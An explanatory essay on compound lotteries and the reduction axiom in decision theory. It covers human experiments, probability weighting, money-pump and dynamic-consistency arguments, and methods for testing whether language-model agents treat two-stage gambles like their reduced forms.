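# Do language model agents treat compound lotteries as equivalent to their reduced single-stage forms?

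## What a compound lottery is and what the reduction axiom says

A compound lottery is a gamble with more than one stage, in which winning an early stage lets the player enter a further gamble. Suppose a player has a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, which pays 4,000 with probability 80% and nothing otherwise. A player who fails the first stage gets nothing. The overall chance of winning 4,000 is 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20, the same as in a single draw that pays 4,000 with probability 20%. The reduction axiom, part of the standard theory of rational choice under risk, requires an agent to value these two gambles equally.

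Psychologists have offered people this gamble for decades, and in 2022 researchers gave it to GPT-3, an early large language model (a program that answers questions by producing text one fragment at a time). Such models now make choices on behalf of others. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) mentions negotiation, lending and advice on household saving. Outcomes in such settings often depend on more than one chance event. For example, a house buyer's offer may fail, and if it succeeds, the mortgage may still fall through.

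### Reducing a lottery by hand

A simple lottery is a gamble resolved in one step and fully described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. In a compound lottery, an earlier stage determines which gamble the player faces next. *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom* (Segal, 1990) describes the first-stage prizes as tickets for simple lotteries.

To get the reduced form of a compound lottery, multiply the probabilities along each path and add up the paths that end in the same outcome. If branch i comes up with probability qᵢ, and outcome x then follows with probability pᵢ(x), the reduced form gives x the probability

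r(x) = Σᵢ qᵢ · pᵢ(x)

Take a lottery with three branches. With probability 0.5 the player gets a ticket that pays 100 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. With probability 0.3 the ticket pays either 100 or 40, at even odds. With the remaining probability of 0.2 it pays 40 for sure. Then:

- r(100) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.35
- r(40) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.35
- r(0) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.30

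The three probabilities add up to 1. The HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern* shows that this always happens, because the branch probabilities sum to 1 and so do the probabilities inside each branch. The result is therefore a simple lottery.

Experimenters often build compound lotteries from a "double or nothing" bet. In *Reduction of Compound Lotteries with Objective Probabilities*, Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012) describe a coin flip that pays $10 or $2, with the winnings then staked on a second flip. The reduced form pays $20 with probability ¼, $4 with probability ¼ and nothing with probability ½. In another of their lotteries, the first flip pays $10 or $20, and only the $10 goes on to double or nothing. It is much harder to see at a glance that this lottery reduces to a ¾ chance of $20.

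Under the reduction axiom, an agent is indifferent between any compound lottery and its reduced form. Indifference is hard to test with a single choice. Kaivanto and Kroll (2014), in *Alternation Bias and Reduction in St. Petersburg Gambles*, point out that expected utility theory does not predict which option an indifferent agent will take, so choosing the single-stage gamble once does not show that the agent prefers it. Favouring one form over many choices is stronger evidence of a preference, and an agent that gives up money to get the form it favours is not indifferent.

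### Putting a price on the difference

In expected utility theory, each outcome has a numerical utility, and a lottery's value is the sum of those utilities weighted by their probabilities. If the utility of an amount is its square root, the agent is averse to risk. The utility of 4,000 is then about 63.2, and a 20% chance of it has an expected utility of about 12.65. A sure amount of 12.65², or 160, has the same utility, so 160 is the lottery's certainty equivalent, the sum that the agent finds exactly as good as the gamble. For an expected-value maximiser, which ranks gambles by average payoff alone, the certainty equivalent would be 800.

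The two-stage version has the same expected utility. Its second stage has an expected utility of 0.80 × 63.2 ≈ 50.6, and a 25% chance of reaching that stage again gives 12.65. The agent is strongly risk-averse and still reduces the lottery perfectly, so measuring an agent's risk aversion does not show whether it obeys the axiom.

An agent might value money at face value but distort probabilities, for example by treating a 20% chance as 26%, a 25% chance as 29% and an 80% chance as 61%. It would price the single-stage gamble at 0.26 × 4,000 = 1,040. In the two-stage version, it would first price the second-stage ticket at 0.61 × 4,000 = 2,440, then price a 25% chance of that ticket at 0.29 × 2,440, or about 708. The compound-risk premium is the certainty equivalent of the reduced form minus that of the compound lottery, which here is about 332. The premium is zero for an agent that reduces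 compound lotteries and negative for one that prefers them to their reduced forms.

This agent still satisfies compound independence, which requires only that it value the whole gamble more highly when a second-stage ticket is replaced with a better one. Compound independence is easy to confuse with the independence axiom, which says that mixing each of two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. In Healy's decision-theory primer in *ExpEcon Methods*, reduction together with either form of independence implies the other. Someone who violates the independence axiom must therefore violate compound independence or reduction, and Harrison and colleagues stress that it is far from obvious which.

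### How the axiom got its name

For a long time, people used the reduction assumption without stating it. Kaivanto and Kroll find it in the St. Petersburg paradox, which Nicolaus Bernoulli posed in 1713. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with each toss. Writing the chance of a first head on toss i as (½)ⁱ reduces a sequence of tosses to a single probability.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who axiomatized expected utility in the 1940s, stated the rule as postulate 3:C:b of their system and described it as part of an "algebra of combining". They also saw that it excludes the preferences of people who enjoy or hate suspense, for whom two draws may be better or worse than one even at identical odds. On the last page of their book, in a passage that Harrison and colleagues reproduce, they suggest that a theory can include such a "utility of gambling" only if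 it gives up 3:C:b. They hoped somebody would develop such a theory and expected the mathematics to be hard.

The independence axiom, by contrast, appears nowhere in von Neumann and Morgenstern's text, although their theorem needs it, as Fishburn and Wakker show in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*. Von Neumann and Morgenstern mixed whole classes of equally good lotteries, which implicitly requires that any member of a class can replace another in a mixture. Edmond Malinvaud cleared up the resulting confusion in 1952.

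In the same year, Samuelson (1952), in *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom*, spelled out the reduction step and distinguished it from indifference between the two forms. Writing down the reduced form is a matter of definition, and "only algebra, not human behavior, is involved", but indifference is a requirement on how an agent behaves. Some later writers also treated reduction as a definition and applied the theory only to lotteries already reduced, while others stated the indifference as an axiom. One theorist cited by Kaivanto and Kroll called this axiom "perhaps the strongest assumption in the utility axioms".

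The reduction axiom still tends to get little attention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) mentions it in a parenthesis, as a technical assumption, before discussing the four axioms it treats as substantive: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) evaluates language models on the same four axioms. It defines them over simple lotteries and does not list reduction separately, so a model could satisfy all four without ever being given a two-stage gamble.

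### When nobody states the probabilities

So far every probability has been given, but in 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a problem in which some are not. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, a second holds red and black balls in an undisclosed mix, and a correct bet on the colour of a ball wins $100. In the pattern that Healy describes, people prefer to bet on the first urn whether the winning colour is red or black. No probabilities can justify both preferences, since red and black would each have to be less than half likely in the second urn. Uncertainty without given probabilities is called ambiguity, and avoiding it whichever colour one may bet on is called ambiguity aversion. Second-order beliefs, which are probabilities over what the true probabilities might be, connect ambiguity to compound lotteries. If an agent thinks it equally likely that the second urn is 80% red or 20% red,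 its bet on red from that urn is a two-stage gamble with a reduced probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. If the agent also obeys the reduction axiom, it has no reason to prefer the first urn.

### What counts as a model's preference

Economists often identify a preference with a disposition to choose, whereas most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, take it to be a judgment that explains choices. The first definition is the workable one for a language model. A model asked the same question many times may sometimes answer A and sometimes B, so its "preference" is a distribution over sampled answers.

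Buchanan and Foster make this precise for one-word answers. Before it answers, a model computes a score for every possible next fragment of text. If the scores for the labels A and B are u(A) and u(B), then among answers that name one of the two, A comes up with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[u(A) − u(B)] / τ))

Here τ is the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the model picks A about 73% of the time at τ = 1, about 88% at τ = 0.5 and about 62% at τ = 2. As τ approaches zero, the model picks A every time. The scores are the same in each case, so a report that a model "always" chose the single-stage gamble is hard to interpret without the temperature.

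Option order can matter even more. Buchanan and Foster gave twelve models menus on which A and B were the same investment, and the models answered without first writing out their reasoning. On their index, an even split would score 1 and always choosing the same label would score 0. Nine of the twelve models averaged below 0.1, the score for a split of about 95 to 5. Buchanan and Foster see no economic harm in this, because the investments are identical. But it is a serious problem for a test of reduction, because a model that obeys the axiom is indifferent between the two options, and the habit of favoring one label determines the choice when a model is nearly indifferent.

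Their remedy is to ask every question twice with the labels swapped, and to take half the difference between the two score gaps. Suppose being listed first adds 3 points to an option's score, and the compound lottery otherwise scores 0.5 higher than its reduced form. When the compound lottery is listed first, the gap in its favour is 3.5, and at τ = 1 the model picks it 97% of the time. When the reduced form is listed first, the gap in its favour is 2.5, and the model picks it 92% of the time. Half the difference between the gaps is 0.5, the compound lottery's original advantage. This method assumes that being listed first adds about the same amount in both versions. It also doesn't remove other effects of presentation. When Buchanan and Foster added a third option that was clearly worse than the other two, the odds between the original pair shifted, in some models by a lot.

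Reasoning models need a different method because they write out intermediate thinking before answering, and that thinking can lead to a different answer on each run. The scores at the final word describe only one run, so researchers have to sample whole answers. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, did this with 54 models, most of them at a medium level of reasoning. They asked each lottery question at least ten times and reversed the order of the options in half of the repetitions. Even with lenient cut-offs, only 29 of the 54 models were competent and consistent enough for the researchers to interpret their scores. The more capable models were more coherent.

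With stakes of $10, the models often treated the question as a maths problem and gave the answer that maximises expected value. Differences between them emerged only at stakes of $1,000 or more. In the sample answers that Fish and colleagues print, Grok 4.20 chose a 1% chance of $10 million over a sure $30,000, while Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the sure money. A small-stakes test could therefore overstate how well models satisfy the reduction axiom, because a model that only computes expected values will value the compound and reduced forms equally. A model's lottery scores also did not predict how risky its advice was when people described real dilemmas, so a preference measured on lotteries may not extend much beyond them.

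The certainty equivalent is a finer measure than a single choice. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) derives it from the point at which a model expresses indifference between a gamble and a sure payment, with 100 repetitions at a temperature of 1. Measuring it for both the compound lottery and its reduced form would give the model's compound-risk premium.

### Three questions to keep apart

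Computing the reduced form is an arithmetic problem with a right answer, which is 20% for the opening gamble. We can test whether a model can do this by asking it for the answer.

A model that can calculate the reduced probability does not necessarily choose as if the two forms were equal. It might correctly state the overall chance of winning as 20% when asked, yet consider only the attractive 80% chance in the second stage when offered the gamble. It might also price the two forms alike for a poor reason, such as considering the prize and ignoring the odds.

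The case that an agent should treat the two forms as equal looks strong for two coin flips a second apart. It is weaker when months pass between the stages, or when one stage is a coin flip and the other is doubt about whether the coin is fair. *A challenge to the compound lottery axiom* contends that when the stages resolve at different times or involve essentially different kinds of uncertainty, the reduced lottery can leave out something the decision maker cares about.

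## What an agent gives up when it violates reduction

An agent can violate the reduction axiom and still satisfy most of the rest of expected utility theory. What it loses depends on whether it satisfies compound independence and the independence axiom. Reduction relates a compound lottery to a simple one, compound independence relates two compound lotteries, and the independence axiom applies only to simple lotteries.

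### Why reduction and compound independence imply independence

Suppose an agent prefers a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. If it satisfies both reduction and compound independence, another of its preferences follows:

1. By compound independence, the agent prefers a 25% chance of a ticket for the sure 3,000 to a 25% chance of a ticket for the 80% gamble. Missing the ticket pays nothing in both cases.
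2. By reduction, a 25% chance of the 3,000 ticket is exactly as good as a plain 25% chance of 3,000, and a 25% chance of the other ticket is exactly as good as a plain 20% chance of 4,000.
3. By transitivity, the agent prefers a 25% chance of 3,000 to a 20% chance of 4,000.

The last line is what the independence axiom requires, and the same steps work for any lotteries and any mixing probability. Segal derives expected utility theory from the two axioms plus continuity, which rules out sudden jumps in preference as probabilities change slightly.

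Most subjects choose differently, taking the sure 3,000 in the first choice and the 20% chance of 4,000 in the second (Dillenberger, 2010, *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior*). This pattern is a version of the paradox that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Anyone who chooses this way and has transitive preferences must give up either reduction or compound independence.

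We can't tell from an agent's choices among simple lotteries which axiom it violates, because Segal also proved that each axiom on its own is compatible with any preferences over simple lotteries. An agent with any ranking of simple lotteries in which more money is better can satisfy reduction by valuing every compound lottery as its reduced form. It can instead satisfy compound independence by replacing each second-stage lottery with its certainty equivalent and valuing the resulting simple lottery, since a better second-stage lottery has a higher certainty equivalent. We can only find out which method an agent uses by offering it a compound lottery.

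### Valuing a gamble forward and backward

Hajimoladarvish and Shashidhara (2024), in *Using eye-tracking to examine strategies for evaluating compound lotteries*, call the two methods forward and backward. A forward agent multiplies the probabilities first and values the reduced form. A backward agent starts with the last stage, prices each ticket, and treats those prices as the first-stage prizes. Harrison and colleagues point out that the backward agent discards the second-stage probabilities before it considers the first stage, so it could not write down the reduced form afterwards.

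The two methods can give quite different answers. Consider an agent that values money at face value but weights probabilities with a formula named after the economist Drazen Prelec:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^0.65)

The agent treats a 1% chance as about 7% and a 90% chance as about 79%. Suppose it is offered a 50% chance of a ticket that has a 50% chance of paying 100.

- Forward: the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Since w(0.25) ≈ 0.290, the gamble is worth about 29.0.
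- Backward: since w(0.5) ≈ 0.455, the ticket is worth about 45.5. A 50% chance of 45.5 is then worth 0.455 × 45.5, or about 20.7.

The backward agent's compound-risk premium is about 8.4, a third of the gamble's expected value. An expected-value maximiser values the gamble at 25 whether it works forward or backward. Working forward, it calculates 0.25 × 100 = 25. Working backward, it prices the ticket at 50 and a half chance of getting the ticket at 25. It therefore satisfies reduction, as does any agent that maximises expected utility with the same utility function at both stages.

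The gap grows with the number of stages. If the 25% chance of winning 100 is split into n equally hard stages, all of which the agent must pass, the backward value becomes 100 × exp(−1.2365 × n^0.35). That is 13.4 for four stages, 3.8 for sixteen and 0.2 for a hundred, although the overall chance of winning stays at 25%. Dillenberger proves more generally that, for a broad class of preferences, any simple lottery can be split into stages, with the final probabilities unchanged, so that the agent values it at barely more than the worst prize.

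The Prelec agent will pay to avoid stages when it must win every one to get the prize, but it will pay to have them when a later stage gives it a second chance. Consider a gamble where the first flip pays 100 on heads, and tails leads to a second flip for the same 100. The reduced form is a 75% chance of 100, which the agent values at 64.1. Working backward through the staged form, the agent values the second flip at 45.5, treats that amount as guaranteed, and adds 0.455 times the remaining 54.5. The total is 70.3, which is 6.2 more than its value for the reduced form.

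| Way of weighting probabilities | Two hurdles, forward | Two hurdles, backward | Second chance, forward | Second chance, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face value | 25 | 25 | 75 | 75 |
| Prelec formula | 29.0 | 20.7 | 64.1 | 70.3 |
| Squared, w(p) = p² | 6.25 | 6.25 | 56.25 | 43.75 |

The agent in the bottom row squares probabilities, which departs far from expected utility theory. It still passes every test in which it must win all the stages to get the prize, because p² × q² equals (pq)². Its violation appears only when it can still win a prize after losing the first flip, so a test needs lotteries of that kind to detect it.

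Dillenberger shows that backward agents prefer the single draw in every case exactly when they satisfy a condition he calls negative certainty independence. Under this condition, if a gamble is at least as good as a sure amount, it remains at least as good after both are mixed with a third lottery. The intuition is that certainty has a special appeal, which mixing can only reduce. The Prelec agent fails this condition. It finds a sure 45.5 as good as a 50% chance of 100, but when each is mixed evenly with a sure 100, it values the mixture containing the 45.5 at 70.3 and the other at 64.1. Dillenberger also shows that among agents that weight probabilities by the rank of the prizes, as this one does, only expected-utility maximisers satisfy the condition.

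### Violating reduction without violating independence

An agent can also violate reduction without distorting probabilities, if it distinguishes lotteries by when their uncertainty resolves. In *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, Kreps and Porteus (1978) axiomatised the choices of such agents and showed that no single utility function on payoffs can represent those choices.

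Suppose an agent is risk-neutral about anything it will learn today but has square-root utility for risks that resolve next year. It has a 25% chance of receiving 100.

- If a single draw takes place today, the gamble is worth 25.
- If a single draw takes place next year, it is worth (0.25 × 10)² = 6.25.
- If one coin flip takes place today and another next year, the ticket for next year's flip is worth (0.5 × 10)² = 25, and a 50% chance of that ticket is worth 12.5.

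This agent satisfies the independence axiom within each stage and has a compound-risk premium of 12.5 or −6.25, depending on the date of the single draw. If the experimenter doesn't specify that date, even the sign of the premium is undetermined.

Segal's approach rules this case out by assuming time neutrality: an agent doesn't care when a one-stage gamble resolves. Evren (2017) explains in *Cautious and Globally Ambiguity Averse* that in Segal's 1987 model of ambiguity aversion, a violation of reduction always comes with a violation of independence over simple lotteries. Other models keep expected utility at each stage but let the stages differ. A positive premium therefore doesn't show that an agent distorts probabilities. Testing for that would require offering the agent the same simple lottery with early and with late resolution.

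Segal also derived expected utility theory without reduction, using strictly weaker axioms in its place. These axioms compare compound lotteries by how likely each is to yield a simple lottery that dominates, or is dominated by, a given simple lottery. One simple lottery dominates another if it offers at least as high a chance of reaching every prize level, and a higher chance of reaching some level.

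### When the axiom almost holds

No real agent will be exactly indifferent between a compound lottery and its reduced form, so it matters what a small violation of reduction implies. Chambers and Echenique (2026) answer this question in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, using a relaxed axiom they call ε-reduction.

Fix a best and a worst prize. The agent can then score any lottery by naming the chance of the best prize, with the worst prize otherwise, that it finds exactly as good. Suppose one lottery scores α₀ and another scores α₁. A mixture that gives the first with probability λ and the second otherwise ought to score λα₀ + (1 − λ)α₁. Under ε-reduction its actual score α may miss that figure, but by less than ε:

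|α − (λα₀ + (1 − λ)α₁)| < ε

If this holds for all mixtures, along with continuity and a preference for higher chances of the best prize, then some expected utility function is close to the agent's own utility function. With both scaled from 0 to 1, the two agree on every sure outcome and differ by less than (k − 1)ε on a risky lottery with k possible outcomes. For ε = 0.02, the difference is less than 0.02 with two outcomes and less than 0.06 with four. Somebody who maximises the expected utility function will therefore choose almost as well as the agent would, judged by the agent's own utility function. In the other direction, an agent whose utility is within ε of an expected utility function satisfies the axiom with 4ε in place of ε. Relaxing the independence axiom instead gives a looser bound, which is 16ε rather than 3ε when there are four prizes in all.

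The size of ε varies between models. Chambers and Echenique find that, in a standard model of the Allais pattern, raising the 25% chance of 3,000 to 27% is enough to remove the inconsistency. The Prelec agent's ε is larger. It values a sure 45.5 as much as a 50% chance of 100, a score of 0.5, so an even chance of 45.5 or nothing should score 0.25. It values that lottery at only 20.7, as much as a 13.4% chance of 100, so its score is 0.116 too low.

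The name "ε-reduction" is a little misleading. The mixture in the formula is already a one-stage lottery, so the axiom restricts choices among simple lotteries but not compound ones. When every draw takes place next year, the agent that cares about dates satisfies ε-reduction for any ε, yet it values the two-stage gamble at twice as much as a single late draw. A Prelec agent that works forward obeys the reduction axiom perfectly but still misses ε-reduction by 0.116. A small ε is therefore evidence that an agent is close to expected utility on simple lotteries, but it doesn't limit the compound-risk premium.

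### The argument from identical outcomes

None of this settles whether an agent *should* reduce. The most direct argument that it should runs as follows:

Premise 1: One gamble is better than another only because of the final outcomes it can lead to and their probabilities.

Premise 2: A compound lottery and its reduced form lead to the same final outcomes with the same probabilities.

Conclusion: Neither is better than the other, so a rational agent is indifferent between them.

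The second premise is arithmetic, and defenders of expected utility often build the first into their definitions. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a philosophical defence of the theory, defines a prospect as a probability distribution over final outcomes. On that definition, a compound lottery and its reduced form are the same prospect, rather than two prospects an agent could be indifferent between. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, a forum summary of an argument by the economist Peter Hammond, states the first premise explicitly. If two decision trees make the same results available, an agent should end up with the same ones whichever tree it faces.

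We can strengthen the argument by matching the two gambles event by event. Four cards each show a different result of two coin flips. One ticket pays 100 if both coins land heads, and the other pays 100 if someone draws the card showing two heads. If the coin flips determine the card, the tickets pay the same amount in every state. Chew and Epstein (1990) use an axiom called ordinal dominance, under which a plan that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall, and they draw a parallel between it and reduction. Each ticket is at least as good as the other in every state, so an agent that satisfies the axiom is indifferent between them.

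The argument's weak point is its notion of a final outcome. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a final outcome as capturing everything the agent cares about, and the summary of Hammond's argument likewise counts regret, and even the decision process, as consequences if they ought to affect the decision. Someone who hates waiting can then say that "100 after a nervous year" and "100 at once" are different outcomes, so the two gambles no longer have the same final outcomes and premise 2 fails. If agents may divide outcomes as finely as they like, no choice could violate the axiom.

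To prevent this, *Money-Pump Arguments* treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. This seems right, but it leaves us with the question we started with, because we have to decide whether a dislike of waiting is rational before we can say whether the argument applies to it.

### The argument from exploitation

The next argument is that an agent that pays for a change of wording can be exploited. Suppose the backward Prelec agent owns the two-hurdle ticket, which it values at 20.7. A trader buys the ticket for 21. The trader then offers the agent a 25% chance of 100 for 29, and the agent accepts because it values that gamble at 29.04. The trader uses the old ticket's two flips to settle the new bet. The agent has the same chance of the same prize as before but is 8 poorer, and the trader has made 8 without risk.

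Concluding from this story that the agent is irrational requires three premises. The agent must value a gamble differently under different descriptions, the trader must be able to change the description without changing anything the agent cares about, and it must be irrational to pay for what one could have kept for free. The argument works against the Prelec agent, which cares only about money, but not against someone who dislikes hearing the result in stages. That person paid to hear one announcement instead of two, and received what they paid for.

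*Money-Pump Arguments* also requires the victim to know the whole scheme in advance, since losing to somebody who knows more need not be a sign of irrationality. An agent that knows the trader will settle the "single draw" with the same two flips may well refuse to pay 29 for it. The trader also cannot repeat the scheme on the same ticket, because a stable preference for one draw over two is transitive and the agent won't go back to the two-hurdle ticket for nothing. The agent loses 8 once per ticket, which adds up if there are many tickets but is not an endless pump.

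### The argument from dynamic consistency

The last argument concerns plans, and it turns out to be a poor argument for reduction taken alone. It combines three requirements:

1. At each point, an agent chooses by looking only at what it can still reach.
2. An agent carries out the plan that it judged best at the start, unless it learns something it had not allowed for.
3. An agent judges a plan by the final probabilities that the plan gives to each outcome.

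The last of these is reduction, and together the three imply the independence axiom. Suppose an agent prefers the sure 3,000 to the 80% chance of 4,000, and has a 25% chance of reaching a second stage that offers both. If it reaches that stage, it will take the sure money. If it carries out its best plan, then taking the sure money must have been part of that plan. And if it judges plans by their final probabilities, it must prefer a 25% chance of 3,000 to a 20% chance of 4,000.

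The Prelec agent cannot meet all three. If it has a 25% chance of reaching that second stage and works forward, it values the plan to take the sure money at 871 and the plan to gamble at 1,024, so it plans to gamble. But once it reaches the second stage, it values the 80% chance of 4,000 at only 2,743 and takes the 3,000. *Money-Pump Arguments* shows how to exploit this. Before the first stage, a trader offers to leave the agent with the gamble for a fee of 100. If the agent refuses and reaches the second stage, the trader will offer the sure 3,000 in exchange for the gamble, and the agent knows it will accept. Refusing is worth 871 to the agent and paying is worth 924, so it pays. It could have had the same gamble for free by turning down both offers.

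If the agent works backward, it values the plan to take the sure money at 871 and the plan to gamble at 797. It plans to take the money, takes it, and has no reason to pay the trader. This agent is consistent even though it violates reduction, while the agent that obeys reduction gets exploited. Dynamic consistency therefore supports reduction only for agents that also satisfy independence. For other agents, it is, if anything, a reason to violate reduction.

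The backward agent instead forgoes information. It would give up as much as 8.4 to avoid hearing the result of the first hurdle before the second, although hearing it changes neither the odds nor the prize. In the second-chance gamble, however, it would rather hear the flips one at a time than all at once. Dillenberger proves that complete information is always the most valuable kind only for backward agents that prefer a single draw in every case. Other backward agents will sometimes choose partial information over complete information, even when complete information is free.

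### Caring about when the uncertainty ends

The agents that Kreps and Porteus describe have the best justification for violating reduction. Early knowledge is normally useful, since someone who knows next year's income can decide better how much to save. Paying for knowledge for that reason is consistent with reduction, because better decisions lead to different final outcomes. Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) ask the reader to imagine instead that everything they will ever consume is already determined but unknown to them, and ask how much they would pay to find out now. Since finding out can't change what they will consume, any payment is for the knowledge itself.

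Paying to learn the outcome sooner does not seem irrational, since a year of not knowing is part of how a person's life goes, just as the prize is. Someone may also care how the news arrives. Dillenberger's example is an anxious student who wants an exam grade as soon as possible but would rather wait for the final grade than receive the marks question by question.

This defence covers only real differences in timing. *A challenge to the compound lottery axiom* offers a weaker axiom for such cases and keeps independence at each stage. Neither justifies an agent that pays a premium when both coins land within a second of each other. Preferences about timing may also be more complex than the framework of Kreps and Porteus allows. In an experiment reported in *The Resolution of Uncertainty in the Value and Probability Domains*, most subjects chose to learn an uncertain value gradually but an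 uncertain probability all at once, and the framework cannot account for that difference.

### A taste for gambling, and the cost of calculation

Some people enjoy the gamble itself. Harrison and colleagues quote the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who worried in 1926 that bets measure belief inexactly because a person may have "a special eagerness or reluctance to bet". They also describe a 1969 proposal by the economist Vernon Smith that people can have different utility functions for different random processes, so a person could value two draws differently from one draw even when the overall odds are the same.

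The appeal to thrill defends a person who violates reduction about as well as the appeal to timing does, since paying for two spins of a roulette wheel is no stranger than paying for a longer film. It is weaker as an objection to the axiom. If the thrill is part of the outcome, the two gambles lead to different outcomes, and reduction doesn't apply to the choice between them. An agent that gets no thrill can't use this defence, and the defence is awkward for an agent that spends a principal's money on its own thrills.

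An agent that skips the multiplication needed to reduce a compound lottery, and sometimes gets the lottery's value slightly wrong as a result, is not obviously irrational. One of the lotteries that Hajimoladarvish and Shashidhara used gives a 75% chance of a ticket that pays 1,000 with probability 0.9 and 4,000 with probability 0.1, and a 25% chance of a ticket that pays 1,000 with probability 0.75 and 2,000 with probability 0.25. The reduced form pays 1,000 with probability 0.8625, 4,000 with probability 0.075 and 2,000 with probability 0.0625, and few people could work that out in their heads.

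But the difficulty of calculation excuses less than it seems to. An expected-value maximiser never needs the figure of 0.8625. It can value the tickets at 1,300 and 1,250 and combine them into 1,287.5, which satisfies reduction without calculating the reduced probabilities. Working backward is a sound shortcut for an agent that takes probabilities at face value, and the Prelec agent's premium comes from its probability weighting. The effort of multiplying also doesn't explain a premium of 8.4 on a gamble where the only calculation is half of a half. If calculation were the obstacle, the premium should disappear once someone writes the reduced probabilities next to the gamble.

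## How people choose when every stage has a stated probability

People often fail to reduce compound lotteries even when they know every probability. The best-known evidence is in *Prospect theory*, where Kahneman and Tversky (1979) asked 141 people to imagine a two-stage game. The game has a 75% chance of ending at the first stage with no prize. Otherwise the player moves on to the second stage and gets either a sure 3,000 or an 80% chance of 4,000, depending on which they chose before the first stage began. Kahneman and Tversky gave other people the reduced form of the same choice, or the second stage alone.

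| Version | Safer option | Riskier option | Share choosing the safer option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage game | 25% chance of a sure 3,000 | 25% chance of an 80% chance of 4,000 | 78% |
| Reduced form | 25% chance of 3,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 | 35% |
| Second stage alone | Sure 3,000 | 80% chance of 4,000 | 80% |

Someone who reduces compound lotteries makes the same choice in the first two rows. If the groups had the same preferences, at least 43% of people would take the safer option in the two-stage game and the riskier one in its reduced form.

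Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people discard whatever the options have in common, a tendency they called the isolation effect. Here both options share the first stage, so discarding it leaves only the second. That would explain why people answered the two-stage game and the second stage alone almost identically.

An agent can produce the same pattern without ignoring the first stage. The backward Prelec agent gives the first stage the same weight for both tickets, so it too takes the sure money in the two-stage game and the riskier option in the reduced form. We also learn little about the compound-risk premium from this pattern, because nobody had to choose between a compound lottery and its own reduced form.

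In 2019, researchers put most of Kahneman and Tversky's questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, with prizes rescaled to local incomes. In every country, participants again chose differently in the two-stage game than in its reduced form. Only one of the 13 contrasts failed to replicate in the pooled data, and it concerned gains and losses. But participants split almost evenly on the reduced form, with 51% choosing the riskier option, compared with 65% in 1979. Both studies used hypothetical prizes.

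### One paid choice or forty

Harrison and colleagues tested compound lotteries against their reduced forms, using 40 pairs of lotteries with real prizes of up to $70. In ten pairs, people chose between a compound lottery and its reduced form. The other 30 pairs formed 15 matched sets of two. In each set, one pair offered a simple lottery and a compound lottery, and the other offered the same simple lottery and the compound lottery's reduced form. Someone who treats the compound lottery and its reduced form as equivalent should choose the same way in both pairs. One group of 62 people made all 40 choices, then rolled dice to determine which one would count. Another 133 people each made one choice and played the chosen lottery for money.

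The people who answered 40 questions did not treat compound lotteries as equivalent to their reduced forms. In one matched set, the simple lottery was a 50% chance of $10. When the alternative was a 25% chance of $20, 87% of people chose the simple lottery. When the same 25% chance was presented as a coin flip for $10 followed by double or nothing, only 39% did. In another set, the share choosing a sure $10 fell from 89% to 63% when the alternative was in compound form. Only these two sets showed a significant difference after a correction for multiple testing. Four sets did under a less strict test, and in all four, people chose the alternative more often when it was in compound form.

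Choices were less consistent in the ten direct pairs. People chose the compound lottery 55% of the time overall, but the share ranged from 29% to 79% across pairs. Two of the pairs appear to be identical in the working paper's list of lotteries. Both offer a choice between a 75% chance of $70 and a coin flip for $35 or $70, with double or nothing on the $35. Yet 34 of the 62 people chose the compound lottery in one pair and 49 did in the other. If the list is right, something other than the lotteries changed many of these choices.

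Harrison and colleagues found no significant violations among the people who answered only one question, but this is weaker evidence for reduction than it sounds. Only 32 of these 133 people got a direct pair, and no pair had more than seven respondents. Of the 32, 19 (59%) chose the compound lottery, a slightly higher share than in the 40-question group. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. On the pair where the 40-question group most favoured the reduced form, 1 of 5 people chose the compound lottery, and on the pair where that group most favoured the compound lottery, 4 of 5 did. These samples are tiny, but the choices look more like the 40-question group's preferences than like indifference.

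Harrison and colleagues also fitted models of risk preferences to the choices, and their conclusion depended on the model. They found violations only in the 40-question group when the model allowed for probability weighting, but would have found them only in the single-question group if they had assumed expected utility. They preferred the probability-weighting model because it fitted better, though only slightly better in the single-question group.

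They do have some support from an earlier experiment that they review. In 1998, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden gave each person one real choice, with a compound problem for one group and its reduced form for another. The groups' choices did not differ significantly.

### The payment rule is a compound lottery too

Experimenters often pay each person for one randomly selected question, which lets them collect many answers at a reasonable cost but adds a stage to every gamble. Someone who chooses a 25% chance of $20 in one of 40 questions has a 1-in-40 chance of playing that gamble, so the overall chance of winning $20 from that question is 1 in 160.

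When only one randomly chosen question is paid, people who satisfy compound independence choose the same lottery in each question as they would if it were the only one. People who reduce the whole session to one big lottery and violate the independence axiom may choose differently. For example, the forward Prelec agent prefers a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000 when that is the only question. If the same choice is one of 40 questions and, for simplicity, the other 39 pay nothing, the sure money becomes a 2.5% chance of 3,000, which the agent values at 290. The gamble becomes a 2% chance of 4,000, which the agent values at 353, so it picks the gamble instead.

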